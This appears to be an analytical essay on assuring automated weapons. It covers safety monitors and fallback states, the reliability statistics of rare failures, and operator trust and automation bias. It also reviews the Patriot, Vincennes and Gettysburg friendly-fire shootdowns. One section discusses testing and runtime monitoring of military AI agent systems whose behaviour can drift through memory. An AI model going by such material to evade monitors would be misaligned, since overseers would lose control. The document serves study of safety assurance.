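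The calculation is fairly simple. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses roughly 140 metres of height while pulling out at five times the force of gravity, not counting the height it loses while rolling upright. The system needs the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, a good map, and a margin for error. It works the same way whether the pilot has fainted, misread an instrument or become absorbed in a target. It also has a clear safe fallback, because climbing is almost always safer than continuing towards the ground. The engineers made it act as late as possible, so it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

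For a targeting system, the obvious fallback is to hold fire. This works for a munition that searches for radars, because the worst result is usually a wasted munition, provided it can come down somewhere empty. It works much less well for a warship's last defence, because the ship may be lost if the monitor wrongly blocks a shot at an incoming missile. Both firing and holding fire can kill people, and which is safer depends on the target.

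A monitor also can't easily check what the target is. It can check where the weapon is pointing, how fast the target is moving, and how many shots the weapon has fired. It could block any shot at an aircraft that correctly answers a coded radio challenge, but that wouldn't protect a friendly aircraft whose radio has failed. To recognise that aircraft, the monitor would need software about as complex as the weapon's own, which would be just as hard to test. If the monitor and the weapon used the same radar, the same jamming could mislead both.

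### Combining different kinds of evidence

A monitor can still allow a strong claim about rare failures without an enormous number of trials. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby considered a system in which a complex part, A, does the work. If A fails dangerously, a simple part, B, brings the system to a safe state, so the system fails only if both parts fail.

Two ordinary programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different probability for B, namely the chance that it contains any fault at all. If B has no faults, it will work on every input, including the ones that defeat A. Therefore:

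chance of system failure ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B has a fault)

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through an example in which both chances are one in 1,000, so multiplying them gives one in a million. The two parts can still fail for a shared reason, such as a requirement that everyone misunderstood. The example adds one in 100,000 for this, the lowest figure British nuclear engineers may claim, which brings the total to about 1.1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that total directly would take about 270,000 failure-free trials, compared with about 3,000 for the claim about A alone.

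More than 90 percent of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. Even if both parts were ten times better, the total risk would fall only to about 1.0 in 100,000. The argument also requires a guaranteed safe state, a reliable way to detect that A has failed, and a B simple enough that it might be faultless. A weapon could meet these conditions for the claim that it never fires outside a set area, as long as it can determine its position, but it could hardly meet them for the claim that it never attacks a friendly aircraft.

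Part of the evidence for B is expert judgement, and it is easy to overestimate how much that can support. Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that a component fails less than once in 100,000 demands. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, shows that this isn't enough to justify assuming even a one in 1,000 chance of failure. In the worst case, the remaining 1 percent of doubt is about a component that fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be slightly over one in 100. To justify one in 1,000 in this way, the engineer would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure. Failure-free trials make the worst case less likely, so judgement and testing together can support a stronger claim than either could alone.

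Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station is a practical example of combining evidence. Experts could accept one failure in 1,000 demands from its protection software partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, and they could make a stronger claim for that system. Bishop and colleagues report that after the station was licensed, extensive tests that did represent its real demands supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

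Militaries also want to combine results from different stages of testing. A 2023 report for the Pentagon's operational test office, *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* by Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, describes Bayesian methods that pool results from contractors' tests, developmental trials, live firing, simulation and operational trials. Pooling uses information that a military would otherwise waste, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give each source.

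For example, suppose a weapon completes 30 firings and 10,000 simulated runs without a failure. If a simulated run counts as much as a firing, the testers can rule out failure rates above 0.03 percent. If it counts for a hundredth as much, they can rule out only rates above 2.3 percent. They can estimate how much it should count by comparing simulated and real results, but mostly for common failures, because 30 firings will include few rare ones, if any.

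### Proposals for systems built on AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, using other software and remembering what it has done. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Such a system could influence which targets people approve, even though it doesn't fire weapons.

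*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions that hold less well for AI agents. One is that the system being tested stays the same, but an agent that keeps memories can behave differently from one week to the next without any update. Another is that testers can describe the system's inputs beforehand, but an agent may choose its own sources. Several agents working together may also fail in ways that none of them would alone, for example when each produces a reasonable plan and the plans conflict.

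The researchers conclude that current evidence can't support a broad claim that such a system is safe, but that narrower claims may be possible once the methods mature. They propose that testers define a limited set of missions, judge the agent's whole sequence of actions instead of just its final answer, and measure how much its behaviour varies when they repeat the same task. They also want software to enforce hard limits while the agent runs, as a runtime monitor does. They did not assess whether people could supervise such agents effectively.

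Some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring the system in service. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest that test results should expire under conditions set beforehand, with a named owner responsible for any remaining uncertainty. For military software that changes quickly, Schmidt and Guertin similarly propose that AI tools help generate tests and that validated results from developmental trials count towards operational trials, while independent testers keep oversight.

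Expiry dates would stop a military from relying on old results for a system that has since changed, but they would also limit how much evidence it could accumulate. If a programme could run only 100 trials before the results expired, its trials could never show that the failure rate was below about 3 percent, however many years it continued.

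## How do operators learn where a system will fail?

What testers learn about a weapon's limits is useful only if it reaches the people who decide when to use the weapon. They need a mental model of how the weapon behaves and where it goes wrong. They can build one from manuals, simulators, exercises, experience, incident reports and the system's own explanations, but all of these tend to give them more information about ordinary conditions than about rare failures.

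### Control by prediction

Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into two abilities. Operators have to predict how the system will behave where they plan to use it, including when it will fail, and correct it if it behaves differently. A sailor watching a Phalanx gun can do some of both. The crew that launches a Harpy can't correct it in time, so the crew can control it only by predicting its behavior before launch. If a crew knows that its munition mistakes one kind of airport radar for a military one, it can decline to launch near airports.

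In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, the ability to intervene, from indirect control, the trust one can have in a system's performance. They note that the first American directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, concentrated on design and required rigorous testing while the services worked out training and doctrine. American diplomats defended this emphasis by pointing out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every recommended strike exercises little judgement.

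Operators need to know under what conditions a weapon fails, as well as how often. Suppose a weapon fails one time in ten under one type of jamming, which is present in 1 percent of uses, and never fails otherwise. A crew that knows this and can recognise the jamming can switch the weapon off when it is present and avoid every failure. A crew that knows only that the failures happen during "heavy interference", which is present in 20 percent of uses, has to give up a fifth of the weapon's uses to avoid the same failures. A crew that knows only the overall failure rate, one in 1,000, has to accept that rate or not use the weapon.

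The last crew illustrates Scharre's distinction between a system's usual behaviour and its limits. The crew could correctly predict the weapon's behaviour 999 times out of 1,000 and still not know which situations to avoid. Choosing a simpler weapon has a drawback too. Scharre notes that the systems operators understand best also work in fewer environments.

### Manuals, simulators and exercises

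A manual can list the conditions in which the weapon has worked, such as temperatures, ranges and target speeds. The list helps only if the crew can tell whether those conditions hold. For example, a warning that the weapon confuses two radar models is of little use to a crew that doesn't know which models are nearby.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that a system could warn its operators when it nears the edge of its envelope, or that designers could add a safety margin. But they concede that the edge may be hard to detect, and that how to check whether a stated envelope is right remains an open research question.

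It may be impossible to list all the conditions in which image-recognition software works reliably, for the same reason that testers can't list all the conditions to test. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an opinion article by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes a program that recognised a school bus and a fire engine in normal positions but not in unusual ones, such as lying on their sides. Image recognition has improved since 2019, so such mistakes may be rarer, but a crew can't learn from a lower error rate which images will cause the remaining errors.

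Simulators are good at teaching crews about known failures. An instructor can show trainees a failure five times in an afternoon even if it happens only once in 10,000 engagements. But in a simulator built before anyone knew about the F-22's date-line fault, pilots would have crossed the International Date Line without a problem. Exercises with real equipment can reveal failures that the instructors don't know about, although the "enemy" is usually a friendly unit using tactics that its own side knows.

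Even when operators know what has failed, they may not understand what the system is doing as a result. Scharre's example is Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its airspeed sensors froze. The autopilot disengaged, handing control to the pilots. Within 11 seconds, they recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally. They then made a series of errors that stalled it, and kept misreading its behaviour until it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre partly blames poor displays and opaque automation, and thinks pilots of a simpler aircraft would probably not have been so confused.

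### Why experience misleads

Suppose a weapon fails once in 10,000 engagements, and an operator has seen 500. The chance that the operator has seen it fail is 1 − 0.9999^500, or 4.9 percent. About 95 out of 100 such operators will never have seen a failure, and they may reasonably feel that they know the weapon well. But if the weapon failed ten times as often, 61 percent of them would still have seen no failures.

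Together, the 100 operators have seen 50,000 engagements, which should include about five failures. They will learn from a failure only if someone notices it, reports it, and passes the report on to the other crews. If each of these steps happens half the time, only one failure in eight reaches the other crews. The expected number of failures shared this way is then about 0.6, and there is a 54 percent chance that none are shared.

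Failures can be harder to notice in war than in most other uses of automation. Scharre presumes that people eventually find out how even an unsupervised system performed, as a homeowner returning to a cold house discovers that the thermostat failed, but this seems too optimistic for weapons. When a munition destroys itself by diving on a radar far behind enemy lines, its crew may learn only that the radar stopped transmitting. If the target was a civilian weather radar, the crew might record the attack as a success. A missing friendly aircraft is much more likely to start an investigation, so crews will tend to learn more about the danger to their own side than to civilians.

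The weapon's own records may contain the same error the weapon made. A battery that misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a missile will log that it fired at a missile. Investigators need separate evidence, such as flight plans or another unit's radar tracks, to find the error.

Software updates also make operators' experience out of date. If the weapon gets new software four times a year and an operator sees 500 engagements a year, only about 125 will involve the current version. The operator has a 1.2 percent chance of having seen that version fail, and all 100 operators together should expect to see only about one failure. Crews may also keep avoiding a condition after engineers have fixed the failure it caused, while trusting the weapon in a condition where only the new version fails.

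### Reporting near misses

A military can learn faster if operators also report near misses. Suppose operators approve each shot, and catch ten wrong recommendations for every one that leads to a mistaken attack. The 100 operators would then have 50 near misses to report as well as five failures. If one event in eight became a shared lesson, there would be about seven lessons, compared with 0.6 from the failures alone.

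Seven failures may be enough to show a pattern, such as jamming that was present every time. To find one, analysts need each report to include the software version and the conditions. They also need to know how often the same conditions arose without a failure. If a weapon failed five times under jamming, its failure rate was 10% if it met that jamming 50 times, but 0.01% if it met it 50,000 times.

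Near misses are easiest to collect while a person still approves each attack and can catch the system's mistakes. Once the weapon acts alone, the same mistakes either become attacks or go unnoticed. An army that moves from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous use therefore loses many of its warnings just as it comes to depend more on predicting where the weapon will fail.

Operators may also be unwilling to report that they nearly approved a wrong target if commanders punish them for admitting mistakes. Reports must then lead to a warning or repair in time, which did not happen at Dhahran even though the Patriot's timing error was already known.

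### Do operators trust the machine too much?

Operators who don't know where a system fails may accept its output without enough checking (automation bias) or reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that researchers call trust calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers usually test this by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it.

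*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. In each of ten trials, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, the cadet then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under, had some university education, and had done the same task in 2022.

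In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. These figures include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The adjustment matters because the cadets got 77 percent right in practice while the public got only 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

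The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably greatly exaggerates their aversion to algorithms. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, and judging by the number of trials, the 45 percent seems to include many trials in which the participant's first answer already agreed with the AI.

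It isn't clear that training made the cadets better. They had more knowledge and experience of AI than the public, but in the researchers' statistical model this background did not predict fewer errors. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that military education caused the difference. West Point also selects its students, and those who volunteered for the study may have been unusually careful.

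The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when the description said it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate, so the cadets were responding only to the claim about testing. If real crews do the same, a test report that overstates a weapon's reliability will make them overconfident.

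*Black Box Warfare*, a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments using a close copy of a real system that recommends targets. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The experiments show which source participants trusted more, but not whether they would notice a wrong recommendation from either.

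An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), compared the effects of right and wrong machine output. Fifty-four officer cadets each watched 12 video clips, and another 27 cadets watched blurred versions. In each clip, a stranger pulled out either a gun or a harmless object, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels, either right or wrong, that imitated those of image-recognition software.

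The labels, whether right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions. Correct labels did not clearly help even when the cadets needed help. In one clear scene, the cadets had an estimated 94 percent chance of deciding correctly if the stranger had a rifle but only 32 percent if he had an oddly shaped camera, and correct labels made no detectable difference.

The Australian samples were too small to rule out important effects. In the blurred version of the rifle scene, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label, but even this gap was not statistically significant. The cadets could also see the stranger for themselves, while an operator who sees only a symbol on a screen has much less to check the machine against.

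These experiments are good evidence against the idea that soldiers will obey any machine, but much weaker evidence about how they respond to one that is almost always right. In the West Point study, about half the advice was wrong, so participants had plenty of reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People may stop checking a consistently accurate system because they almost never find an error.

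Researchers can't easily test vigilance at realistic failure rates, for the same reason that testers can't easily find rare failures. The 236 cadets made 2,360 identifications. If the advice had been wrong one time in 10,000, the chance that no cadet received any wrong advice would have been 79 percent. The study also didn't test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, which is a serious risk for someone supervising a weapon that fires by itself.

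John Hawley, an Army psychologist who helped study the Patriot's mistaken shootdowns, wrote in a 2017 report that people are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of supervising automation (quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*). Larwood and colleagues suggest that militaries watch for unusual patterns in how operators accept a system's decisions. An operator who approves 5,000 recommendations in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not checking them, but the results would not show this if all 5,000 were correct.

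### When explanations help

A system could also explain its decisions, so that operators can judge each one instead of relying on its past record. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the participants' reluctance to act on the machine's recommendations. This helps if the recommendations are good, but an explanation that also makes operators trust bad ones does more harm than good.

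Research on civilian tasks shows that explanations can lead people to trust a system too much or too little. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that explanations can improve people's mental models of a system, but that those that mean little to users can make them underestimate its accuracy. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. In a study of brain imaging, detailed explanations from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendation was wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a finding that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

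Explanations work better when they give people something to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier evidence that showing where and why an AI might fail improves people's decisions more than explaining its reasoning in general terms. In its own study of people answering questions with an AI's help, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. The output "missile, 97 percent confidence" gives an air-defence crew nothing to check. "Missile, based on speed and angle of descent; no reply to radio challenge" would prompt the crew to ask whether the target could be a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, diving towards its base.

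Another approach is to make operators think before they accept a recommendation. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 study in which people overrelied less when they had to engage with an explanation before deciding. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests asking users why the recommendation might be wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes tools that add friction to the decision, so that operators keep using their own judgement.

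These measures take time, which a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile may not have. An operator who answers the same question thousands of times and almost never finds a mistake may also start answering automatically. Nobody can read a fully autonomous weapon's explanation in time to stop its attack. Investigators could use the explanation afterwards to work out what went wrong, but that would help only crews who were warned before launching the same weapon.

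## What does the record of automated air defences show?

Air-defence crews have used highly automated weapons in combat since the 1980s, and their mistakes have led to several official investigations. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. US Navy cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and one of the Navy's own fighters in 2024. In all four cases people were supervising the weapon or giving the orders, so the record shows how crews and machines fail together, and a machine operating alone might fail differently.

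### How a Patriot battery fires

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly at that height, and a country under nuclear attack will accept a high risk of mistakes.

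The Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the Army was too pleased with the results and trusted automatic mode too much from then on.

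During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. They had no general task of shooting down aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, such as the HARM, which home in on radars.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq to its base at Ali Al Salem. The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight path, and the Tornado's path matched that of an anti-radiation missile as the aircraft began to descend, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based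 on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Their battery challenged the Tornado by IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a radio signal and waits for the correct reply, but none came. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version of IFF, was working. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. It had passed a check on the ground before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission.

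All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment, and the Board counted this as a cause too. But if the Tornado's whole IFF had lost power, it could not have replied in Mode 1 either, so the second check may have offered less protection than it seemed.

The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew was working on its own, not that the weapon was autonomous. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

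The American investigation found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF. The British Board listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the route that planners had given the aircraft. The British list is more useful for preventing another accident. Planners should expect some aircraft to return without a working IFF, even though nobody could have known that this one's would fail, and the Army could have narrowed the criteria before the war.

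### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White near Karbala in central Iraq as he was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. The two accounts of why this happened differ on basic facts.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports the official summary from Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East. According to the summary, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The agreement made everyone more confident that it was a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not explain how the batteries confused a jet with a much faster missile.

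In Hawley's account, the system was tracking a false ballistic missile produced by radar interference, not the jet. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, and one did. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, it switched on its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

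In Hawley's version, the jet never had to look like a ballistic missile, which explains how the system could confuse two such different objects. But his is a personal account from 14 years later, and according to the public summary, the batteries detected the aircraft itself. Central Command also describes officers who believed a wrong identification and deliberately ordered an attack, whereas Hawley describes a launch that the officer in charge did not intend.

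Hawley says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he didn't stop the engagement, whereas Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true, since a board can recommend a reprimand that is never issued. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the official summary did not specify which ones.

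The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war, wrote that there is often too little data to establish exactly what caused such incidents. But on either account, the safeguards were weaker than they looked. A second battery's report does little to confirm the first if the same interference, or the same fault in identical software, can mislead both batteries. If Hawley is right, a precaution that commanders introduced after the first accident helped cause the second, 11 days later. No peacetime trial of the Patriot would have included that precaution, because it did not exist before the war.

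### Eighteen percent or one in a million?

Patriots fired in 11 engagements during the campaign. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, so Hawley puts the share of mistakes at two in 11. The Defense Science Board compared the same two losses with the number of times a battery might have seen a friendly aircraft. There were 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition flights, and the Board put the number of possible observations "in the millions". If every battery had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations.

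| What is counted | Mistaken attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 2 of 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | 2 of about 2.5 million | about 1 in 1.2 million |

All three rates are correct. Coalition aircraft made about 4,600 flights for every Iraqi missile that a Patriot engaged. With one mistaken attack per 20,500 flights, there were about 0.22 mistaken attacks for every correct one, or two in every 11 attacks. When there are thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, a mistake that is extremely rare per flight can still account for a large share of attacks.

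The 18 percent figure is the relevant one for an officer deciding whether to delay a launch. Roughly one engagement in five or six was against a friendly aircraft, which is a good reason to take a second look if there is time. But the figure depends heavily on how much the enemy fires. If Patriots had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, it would have been 2 percent, even though the system was no better. If Iraq had fired none, it would have been 100 percent.

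An officer could learn more by grouping the engagements by how the system classified the target. It classified the target as a ballistic missile in ten of them and was correct in nine. The Tornado appears to have been the only target it engaged as an anti-radiation missile, and that classification was wrong. A single case can't establish a failure rate, but it should have made crews much more suspicious of anti-radiation missile classifications than of ballistic missile ones.

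Military planners who want to know how many aircraft they might lose need the rate per flight. At one loss in 20,500 flights, a campaign with 100,000 flights would lose about five aircraft. This rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two losses, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Even if the expected number of losses in 2003 was two, there was a 14 percent chance of having none, and the Army might then have concluded that its batteries were safe for friendly aircraft. Planners also have to weigh the losses against the missiles that Patriots stopped. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable success in nine attempts, and the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counted nine out of nine.

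The rate per observation is the closest to a failure rate per exposure, and the accumulation formula can use it to predict losses in a larger campaign. But most of those millions of observations were easy, because the aircraft answered the IFF challenge or was not flying towards the battery. The Tornado did not answer the IFF challenge, and it was descending towards a battery that had little outside information. Nobody has published how many other aircraft were in that position. If there were 50, the system's failure rate under those conditions was about one in 50. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, that failure should not be counted here, because the battery was responding to interference and not to an aircraft it had observed.

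### What the Army already knew

Hawley writes that some of the same kinds of incident had happened in operational tests before 2003. The Defense Science Board reports that Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly in 2003 and had also performed poorly in many training exercises. Its task force was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting repair. Crews also told stories of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war.

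Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper, which reviewed research on people and automation and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The paper did predict how crews would behave, but it did not predict that an IFF would lose power or that an order to get ready would launch a missile. Its success should also be weighed against forgotten warnings about other systems that never came true. Still, the Army had test results as well as a psychologist's opinion, and they all supported the same conclusion.

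The Army Research Laboratory asked Hawley to study the shootdowns in 2004, after the general in charge of air-defence training at Fort Bliss had emailed to ask how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley found that after 1991 the Army had reduced both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews qualified by carrying out fixed procedures correctly, so they had little practice in judging whether the machine was wrong. Hawley describes an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system".

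The other inquiries support him. The RAF's Board found that the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software, and thought this suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile.

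The Army later changed the software, the radio links and the training. Instructors now use incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when testers departed from the script.

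This history only partly supports the claim that testing can't rule out rare failures. Exercises had exposed the IFF problem and the Army did not fix it, so more testing of IFF would have added little. The interaction between standby launchers and automatic mode is a better example of a failure that testing could not have found.

### Two Navy cruisers

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried an early version of the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. An analyst interviewed by the American Homefront Project (2025) says the people watching the display thought they saw an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The airliner was climbing. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong classification by the computer. In *Machine Failing*, Ding blames both accidents on how the armed forces had bought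 and designed the software.

Much later, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The Gettysburg was escorting the carrier Harry S. Truman, and Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at Navy ships for more than a year. The attacks that night were real, and the carrier's group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones around the time of the mistake, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

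The Gettysburg's systems for recognising friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had regular outages and was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF also had repeated faults. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the cruiser's combat centre while the jets were returning and did not know about the IFF fault. Observers on the ship thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so the crew labelled two approaching F/A-18s "unknown" and then took them for anti-ship missiles.

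The cruiser fired a missile at each aircraft within about a minute. The first destroyed its target just after the crew ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, for reasons the published accounts do not give. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

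The investigation called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough. The ships had been apart for nearly 60 percent of their time at sea. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the public version, so outsiders can't tell how much the investigators blamed the equipment.

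Scharre had named Aegis crews among the few military groups that met the conditions for high reliability. The Gettysburg's crew did not meet them in December 2024, although one badly prepared ship is little evidence about the rest of the fleet. The case also weakens his argument that a person who must approve each attack is a natural fail-safe. This safeguard works when the person checks each target independently. On the Gettysburg, one false belief, that no friendly aircraft were still in the air, led people to attack two of them and target a third.

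### Friendly fire in 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries on the ground. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who suspect at least one Kuwaiti fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says that a single fighter may have fired all three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that in June three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion, though they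 have an obvious interest in taking credit.

On 1 October 2026 a Russian Mi-8 helicopter crashed in the Voronezh region. A Telegram channel claims that a Russian Su-35 fighter mistook it for a drone, but nobody has confirmed this, according to volny.centrum.cz's *To se Rusům nepovedlo* (2026).

If these reports are right, pilots made both mistakes, so neither was a failure of an automated air defence. The mistakes are evidence that people misidentify aircraft too, particularly when drones are in the air. The Kuwaiti case would also show that one person can make the same mistake three times in quick succession, a kind of repetition that Scharre treats mainly as a danger of machines.

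### Would the weapons have done better or worse alone?

The shootdowns don't show how often human supervision prevents mistakes, because the armed forces publish the mistakes that people failed to stop but not the ones they prevented. If Patriot crews in 2003 stopped 18 attacks on friendly aircraft besides the two that went ahead, supervision prevented 90 percent of the mistakes. If they stopped none, supervision made no difference. Hawley's findings on training suggest that the crews caught fewer mistakes than they should have, but he gives no count.

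On his account, the loss of the F/A-18 most resembles a failure of an unsupervised weapon, since the system fired when the officer in charge did not mean it to. By contrast, a program that checked whether the airliner was climbing would not have made the Vincennes crew's mistake, though it might have made others. The Gettysburg's captain had degraded data, and a machine with the same data might also have attacked the jets.

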